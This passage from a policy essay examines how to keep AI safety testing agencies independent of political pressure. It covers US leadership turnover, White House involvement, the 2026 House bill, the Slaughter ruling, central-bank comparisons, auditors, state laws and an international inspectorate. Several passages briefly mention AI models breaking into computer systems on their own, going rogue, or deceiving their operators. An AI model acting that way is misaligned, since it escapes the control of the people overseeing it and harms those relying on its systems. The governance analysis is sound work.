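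Anne Joseph O'Connell, a legal scholar, estimated in *Vacant Offices* (2009) that US government posts requiring Senate confirmation were empty or filled by acting officials between 15% and 25% of the time over several administrations. The US center has done far worse. It lacked a permanent head for almost 19 of the 22 months from Kelly's departure to December 2026, even if Fall counts as permanent. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2023), by Christopher Piper and Lewis, used a survey of federal executives and linked vacancies to lower ratings of agency performance. Such ratings are weaker evidence than measured results, because executives who dislike working without a confirmed boss may give lower marks for that reason.

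A vacancy may also be deliberate. Christina Kinane's *Control without Confirmation* (2021) studied vacancies in the 15 executive departments from 1977 to 2015 and concluded that presidents use empty posts and acting officials to pursue their own policies. An acting head may be easier to direct than a permanent one, because an acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will fill it. Raman already has a Senate-confirmed post, so this incentive is probably weaker for him than for most acting directors.

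The clearest evidence that turnover itself does harm comes from a very different setting, local government in Brazil. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. Such close results are almost a matter of luck, so the towns should have been similar in other ways. Where the mayor's party lost, more municipal school staff were replaced and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Local schools that the town didn't run showed no such drop.

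### How far this applies to a very small agency

These studies found modest harm in organisations with layers of managers, standard procedures and work that repeats every year. A Brazilian school, for example, can usually keep teaching fractions when the mayor changes. The US center's $10 million a year would support only about 40 people, assuming roughly $250,000 each for pay and overheads, with nothing left for computing.

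In an office that small, the director may personally negotiate with developers, recruit scientists and decide which model to test next. Losing that person interrupts all three, which suggests a larger effect than Lewis found. But a new director can meet everyone in a week, and NIST handles the payroll and contracts whoever is in charge. Most of the people with rare skills are on the staff, so the center could probably cope with a weak director better than with the loss of its five best testers.

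Lewis's finding that years spent inside a bureau helped its managers is harder to apply to the center, because the center is only three years old and much of the relevant knowledge is in companies. A career official who had never worked with a frontier model might do worse than an outsider like Burns. The finding about tenure seems more likely to apply, because agreements and trust take time to build at any agency.

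### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing an October report by The Information, says that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, around the time Burns came and went, so the White House's part in running the center goes back at least to the spring. When Cairncross reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments,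 he had already been invited to help manage it.

A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline partly supports this, since the center seems to have had little influence on it even though its staff had tested the model. Testers who work near the president's advisers have a better chance of being heard than testers who must go through two layers of another department.

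The informality is a bigger problem than the distance. Raman is formally responsible for the center's work. If staff also take instructions from the White House, a finding could be dropped without anyone outside knowing who made the decision, and Raman could truthfully tell Congress that he hadn't made it. A formal transfer would at least have made it clear whom to ask.

In a similar case in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump White House placed two appointees with no public health background at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to help control what the agency said. One became acting chief of staff, and the other began sitting in on scientific meetings, according to the Associated Press article *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*. It wasn't clear how much either had changed the agency's work. The better-documented interference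 came before they arrived, when the White House shelved the CDC's detailed guidelines for reopening communities. Counting the political appointees inside an agency is therefore a poor way to measure political control, because officials elsewhere can block its documents.

The public learned of the guidelines from leaked emails. The CDC employs thousands of people and was supposed to be publishing advice, so its silence was noticeable. At the center, a leaker would be one of a few dozen suspects, and outsiders no longer expect reports on American models.

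### What suspicion does to a clean result

Politicised findings do harm even when nobody has altered them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and the center's test catches 90% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If readers trust the center, a clean result lowers their estimate of the risk from 20% to 2.4%:

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

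Now suppose they believe that officials would turn half of all bad results into clean ones. They would expect a flawed model to pass 55% of the time, and a clean result would lower their estimate of the chance that the model is flawed only to about 12%. The testers did the same work in both cases, but in the second case it lost most of its value to the public. A hospital in another country would have to wait for someone else to test the model, and a foreign agency would have to repeat the testing itself.

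If officials want to please the industry, a bad result for an American model is still just as informative, because they have no reason to invent flaws in it. They might have a reason to exaggerate flaws in Chinese models, which would make bad results for those models less believable.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton had been director of national intelligence for two months, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), and he kept that job. He also has regulatory experience as a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

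Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relies on press reports to describe the force's charter because the White House had released few details. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside.

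The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report to Trump. It had started work by 16 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so its report should be due in February 2027. The report will cover AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about break-ins, hacking and attempts to get round their models' safeguards.

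Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael showed the administration was framing model safety as a national security issue. He worries that officials will use this framing to justify secrecy and their own discretion, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights will get less attention. The charter does include civil liberties, and Ferguson's commission enforces consumer protection law, which partly answers his concern. The force has also told developers to report incidents, and the page title of Stan's article mentions "rogue behaviour", so loss of control is still getting some attention.

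A leader's background in intelligence doesn't have to make an agency secretive. Beaumont came to the UK institute from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the institute kept publishing. A bigger worry is that the American report goes to a president who has already said he won't slow the industry down. The officials writing it serve at his pleasure and have little reason to recommend something he has publicly ruled out.

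Two House Democrats doubted the force for other reasons. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity. Trahan's point is hard to dispute, since a later president could abolish the force as easily as Trump created it.

Gottheimer got a partial answer on 3 December, when members of the force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed:

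| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

A month earlier the accord had no public timetable. The center probably could not have persuaded six chief executives to accept one, so their acceptance is evidence that closeness to the president helps. The promised controls also address models that break into systems on their own.

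But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the published dates include no role for the center. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had already asked in November what role government testing would play if companies were also encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators. So far the White House has focused on AI safety as a subject rather than on the office that tests for it. The center's budget hadn't grown by November, though it may be too early to expect more. The largest increase under discussion comes from a bill in Congress.

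Britain openly brought its AI institute closer to the head of government by moving it into the Cabinet Office. The institute received more money that autumn and kept publishing. This suggests that being near the head of government can bring an agency money without silencing it, at least for a few months. However, the institute was already well funded, and the move may have had little to do with the increase.

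After the December meeting, the White House also said that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". It called this the government's assessment. The assessment may well be right, but the announcement came from the White House, after it had met with the companies that made the discoveries, rather than from the government's own testers.

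## Designs that could hold an agency to long-term goals

The White House had no legal obligation to consult its own testers before it declared that the cryptography discoveries posed no widespread threat. No law requires the US center to exist or specifies what it must test or who should lead it, and the UK institute has no statute either. Most proposals for making these agencies last start by establishing them in law.

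### A founding statute

A statute makes an agency harder to redirect, because undoing it takes another vote of the legislature. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the US center's purpose with a press statement. Jay Obernolte, whose bill would write the center into law, calls it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports him but wants the center to concentrate on standards, so people who support a permanent center may not support making its testing permanent.

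Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The terms below come from the text prepared for that vote, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

| Subject | Terms of the bill |
|---|---|
| Name and home | Center for AI Security and Innovation, within NIST |
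| Director | The Commerce Secretary appoints one within three months; no fixed term |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations; a developer's information stays private unless it consents |
| Intelligence agencies | The director must consult them |
| Foreign counterparts | Cooperation allowed, except with those in adversary countries |
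| Power over developers | None |
| Lifetime | Five years from enactment |

Much of what went wrong in 2026 could happen again under these terms. The White House could have a director removed within days, and the center could stop publishing without breaking the law. But the bill would make it harder for officials to overlook the testers, as they apparently did when they took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. The director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The center could also pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns.

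The center's mandate would be to measure AI risks "including" those to national and economic security, which would allow it to study loss of control but not require it to. The threats the text names are mostly attackers and weapons, and comparing American AI with that of adversaries would become a legal duty. An earlier bill, H.R. 8516, listed "safety" among the things the center should evaluate, according to the copy on the website Bill Sponsor. A statute preserves what the majority wanted when it passed, and this one would preserve most of the 2025 narrowing of the mandate.

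Funding is also unsettled. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The $100 million had appeared in a broader draft that he and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June, which FedScoop describes in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

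*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the package's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Accounts up to 1 December mention no floor vote. If the bill hasn't become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Fixed terms for directors

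A director with a six-year term, removable only for misconduct, could publish an unwelcome result without expecting to lose the job over it. This design addresses both turnover and political selection, but it may be unconstitutional in the United States.

Four days after the committee vote, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The law had let a president dismiss them during their seven-year terms only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter because keeping her was inconsistent with his priorities. The Court held, six to three, that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will.

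The justices did not rule on "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The center's director, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would probably be one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that earlier cases allowed protection from removal for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority, though *Slaughter* may have weakened those cases. According to the same analysis, the Court counts issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them in the government's name as executive power, and the center does none of these.

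So Congress might be able to protect a director who only tests and reports. If it later let the center compel access to models or fine developers, that protection would be much harder to defend. American reformers may have to choose between giving an agency those powers and protecting its leaders. Even without those powers, the leaders may not be protected. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices thought the ruling exposed the heads of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but doesn't regulate anyone.

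The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. A president can dismiss one of its governors only for a substantial reason and must give the governor notice and a chance to respond. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) attributes the difference to history, because the founders of the United States already knew the case for shielding a national bank from politics. That historical argument doesn't apply to an AI safety office founded in 2023.

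Congress could still require the Senate to confirm the director. It could also replace the director with a board that needs a quorum, or a supermajority that includes the minority party. Both designs can stop an agency from acting at all. Bipartisan boards also depend on the protection from dismissal that the Court has just removed. Without it, a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Cleary Gottlieb notes that many commissions now have only one or two members, all from one party.

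Britain has no such constitutional barrier. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts, has been a statutory body since 2011. The finance minister needs the consent of a committee of Parliament to appoint or dismiss the Office's chair. Parliament could do the same for the UK institute with an ordinary law.

### What central banks show about relying on law

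Central banks are the best-studied attempt to protect policy from electoral pressure. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom, even if that breaks a promise of stable prices. Many countries therefore leave interest rates to a central bank, whose officials are meant to resist that temptation.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti tested whether central bank independence lowers inflation in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1 on 16 features, such as how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor, whether stable prices are the bank's main goal, and how freely it can lend to the government. They also counted how often governors actually changed. They measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year,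 π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate. Inflation of 100% counts as 0.5 and 900% as 0.9, so a few cases of hyperinflation can't dominate the results.

In industrial countries, central banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no detectable difference, but countries that changed governors more often had higher inflation. Argentina's law, for example, gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989, the bank changed governors an average of 0.93 times a year.

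The US center has changed heads about twice a year since January 2025. Cukierman and colleagues suggested that a central bank is probably not independent if its governors leave more often than every four or five years, because they then serve for less time than the politicians they are supposed to resist. The comparison is limited, since two years at a new office are a small sample beside four decades at a central bank, and a testing office doesn't set interest rates. But by that standard, a statute alone would do little for the center without a president who lets directors stay.

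Low turnover isn't proof of independence either, as the three economists acknowledged, because an obedient governor can stay in office for decades. It also isn't certain that independence causes low inflation. A governor can lose the job because of high inflation, so causation may run the other way. Adam Posen argued in 1993, in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, that independence and low inflation both come from a financial industry that dislikes inflation and has the political strength to defend the bank.

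If Posen is right, an AI safety agency needs defenders more than legal provisions. Banks and hospitals that rely on its results might defend it, as might voters alarmed by rogue AI agents, but they are less likely to do so if they never see its work.

### Money beyond the next budget

Multi-year funding would let an agency start research that takes longer than a budget cycle, and would make it harder to punish the agency for one report. The Federal Reserve funds itself from interest and fees. Congress could appropriate several years' money for the center at once, which is a stronger commitment than the authorisation in Obernolte's bill. However, legislators would give up their yearly chance to correct a badly run office.

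The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had better financial protection than any AI safety agency is likely to get. A 2010 law created it and lets it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter. Congress cut the ceiling on its funding by almost half that summer. The bureau's funding was secure only while its leadership wanted to spend it, so multi-year funding may achieve little without a director who is protected from removal.

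### A duty to publish

A law could require the agency to publish the main result of each test within, say, 60 days of a model's release. It could let the agency withhold details such as the steps of an attack or an unrepaired flaw, but require the director to tell a legislative committee what the agency has withheld and when it will publish it. Officials who wanted to keep results unpublished would have to give a reason, whereas under Obernolte's bill they can do so by taking no action.

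The National Transportation Safety Board's record is encouraging evidence that an agency can bring about change by publishing its findings, even without enforcement powers. The board investigates crashes and can't order an airline to change anything, but by its own count, recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. But grieving families and frightened passengers push for changes after a crash, and there is normally no such pressure to improve a chatbot's safeguards.

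Britain's experience with its fiscal watchdog suggests that ministers should not control when an agency publishes its findings. The Office for Budget Responsibility had to publish forecasts, but the finance minister decided when. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then finance minister, announced large tax cuts without a forecast, although the office had sent him a draft, and investors panicked. Parliament has since given the office power to publish its own assessment when a government announces big measures without asking for one. A similar rule could let an AI safety agency publish its own assessment when a model is released, without waiting for ministers to ask.

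Somebody must also be able to enforce a duty to publish. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office had such a duty and took its reports offline anyway. Still, the duty has a stronger legal basis in the United States than a fixed term, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The main difficulty with a strict duty to publish is that the center depends on developers to let it test their models voluntarily. Obernolte's bill also promises developers a veto over the release of their information. A developer that dislikes publicity could stop cooperating, which could leave the agency with no test results to publish. The law could compel developers to hand over their models, but that would raise the constitutional problem with protected directors again.

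### Keeping testers apart from spies

Separating civilian testing from intelligence work would require separate staff, managers and budgets, and a written record of what passes between the two operations. This would address the narrowing of the agency's mandate and its habit of secrecy, and give foreign agencies a reason to trust its results.

NIST, the center's parent agency, published a standard for generating the random numbers that protect encrypted messages. In 2013, press reports based on leaked documents indicated that the NSA had put a back door into it. NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Because companies around the world use NIST's standards, the damage to its reputation was international. Outside advisers recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers of its own so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

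Obernolte's bill requires the director to consult the intelligence agencies, which is compatible with that advice if the center has enough experts to disagree with them. A competing bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. MeriTalk reports that the reviews would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

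Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. He has a point, since a tester who has never seen classified intelligence about a weapons programme may not know what to ask a model. His bill would also make testing compulsory, which the center cannot do. But the NSA would have little reason to publish a clean result, and foreign agencies would have little reason to believe it. Complete separation from intelligence agencies seems unnecessary, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of a spy agency and still publishes a great deal. It matters more that civilians decide what to test and release.

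### Has the EU AI Office escaped political pressure?

The EU AI Office has the legal basis that reformers want for the other agencies. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million. Developers also can't avoid testing by declining to cooperate.

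The Office isn't independent, however. It is part of the Commission, whose political leaders also want Europe to catch up in AI and avoid a trade war with Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, after months of complaints from industry, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

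The proposal would have given the Office more systems to supervise, and it did not delay the Office's powers over general-purpose models. The pressure fell on the law rather than the Office, and the European Parliament and the member governments had to debate the proposal in public. That is better than an instruction to stop publishing that the public learned about from unnamed officials. But the power to fine is new, and nobody yet knows how the Commission will use it against a large American developer during a tariff dispute.

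National interests have less influence over the EU AI Office because no single government controls it. Europe also has few frontier developers of its own to protect, which makes it easier to be strict. If the leading company were European, the Commission might be as reluctant to slow it down as the US government is.

### Who would control a protected agency?

The democratic objection to these designs is that voters can't dismiss the people who run a protected agency. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that officials answer to the president, who answers to the people, and that if this chain breaks, voters who dislike a decision don't know whom to blame. The Court added that agencies free of the president often become more obedient to Congress, so they still aren't independent. Safety decisions also aren't purely technical. Holding back a model that could help doctors because it could also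 help hackers means weighing one group's lives against another's, which scientists have no special authority to do.

The usual proposal is for elected politicians to set an agency's goal and review its results while experts decide how to meet it. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%, and the bank chooses the interest rate. When inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Members of Parliament also question the bank's officials regularly.

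This arrangement works less well for AI because voters have no published measure of how safe they are. Shoppers notice inflation when a central bank fails, but an AI safety agency could fail for years before any harm occurred. Parliament could set smaller goals that outsiders can check, such as how many frontier models the agency tested before release, how quickly it reported its findings, and how many of the flaws it found have been fixed by developers.

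The objection is strong against an agency that can ban a model on its own authority. It is much weaker against one that measures and publishes, because ministers still make the decisions and voters know what they were told. A good compromise would protect the agency's ability to make and publish its findings and leave the response to politicians, who could still ignore the findings, but the public would know they had done so.

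### Auditors the government doesn't employ

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that if federal agencies can no longer be neutral after the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress should have them supervise private auditors instead. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and choose which auditor examines which developer. This last step matters most because an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the developer picks and pays it, as the six companies in the White House accord will do.

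An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to pay for pollution audits. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors of AI models have the same incentive to please the client, although it is harder to measure whether a model might deceive its operators than to measure smoke.

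Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's factories, but the developers with the most to hide could stay out of an opt-in scheme. Pressure to serve the national interest would also shift from the testers to the clearinghouse that licenses them, a federal body whose leaders a president could probably replace. A president couldn't easily rewrite a private firm's report, but his appointees could withdraw the firm's accreditation or send the awkward cases to a friendlier one.

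State laws avoid the White House more directly. Saxena reports that California, New York and Illinois all have frontier safety laws. California's, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to hire any, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. A state has no army or spy service and isn't racing China, so its officials have less reason to hide a flaw. But California has an economic interest in the developers, many of which pay taxes there.

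The federal government can override state AI laws. A presidential order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding new duties on third-party audits, risk transparency or incident reporting. In exchange, developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations would face federal rules and independent verification. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would make outside review compulsory, which it isn't under the center's voluntary agreements, but would leave the emergency power with a member of the president's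 cabinet.

In November Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws remain in force. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject any bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes, which also include audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A federal minimum that states could exceed would be more durable, because California's rules would stay in place even if a president weakened the federal auditors. However, companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

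### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects should eventually answer to something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect the projects, require audits and check that they met safety standards. An international staff could in principle give the US and Chinese governments findings without either having to rely on the other, which no national agency can do.

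The IAEA's record shows that such a staff can resist the agency's most powerful member state. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded that month anyway, and later searches proved him right. In 2005 the United States opposed his reappointment but failed to prevent it. But the IAEA could not stop the war, and when it finds a violation it can only refer the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

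Those five are also the recognised nuclear powers, and the treaty the IAEA polices doesn't require them to accept its inspections, though all have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. An equivalent arrangement for AI would inspect every country except the United States and China. A useful AI inspectorate would have to ask both to accept compulsory inspections, which the nuclear powers never accepted from the IAEA. It would also have to find secret work. Before 1991, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed the weapons programme elsewhere, and a training run in an undeclared data centre might be harder to spot than a uranium plant.

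Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a milder version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify each country's regulation instead of inspecting companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how countries oversee their airlines. Member countries would refuse AI imports from countries that failed certification. Governments might accept this more readily because no foreign inspector would examine a model. But a country would be judged on its rules and could still enforce them leniently on its own leading AI company. Few governments would ban the best American models if the United States failed certification.

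Under both versions, governments would pursue their national interests on a board where other governments could see and oppose them. That would be useful, but neither version is close to happening, because Kratsios has rejected global governance of AI outright. The closest proposal in Congress comes from Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. Saxena reports that his plan would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, testing protocols and verification methods. An inspectorate would need all three, although the plan wouldn't create one.

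| Design | Failures it eases | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Short horizons; redirection by press release | An expiry date, an empty budget, or a narrow mandate written into the law |
| Fixed term for the director | Turnover; political selection | The *Slaughter* ruling; a loyalist with a long term |
| Multi-year funding | Short horizons | A director who won't spend the money |
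| Duty to publish | Secrecy; voters' ignorance of prevention | Nobody to enforce it; developers who withhold their models |
| Separation from intelligence work | Narrowed mandate; secrecy; distrust abroad | Testers who don't know the threats; compulsory review by the NSA |
| Regulator with power to fine, as in the EU | Dependence on developers' goodwill; control by one government | Postponed rules; trade threats; a local champion to protect |
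| Auditors assigned by a clearinghouse | Influence of developers and politicians over findings | Developers that don't opt in; political control of accreditation |
| State law | Narrowed federal mandate; changes of president | A federal law that overrides it |
| International inspectorate | Rivalry; weakened cooperation | Refusal by the United States or China; secret data centres |
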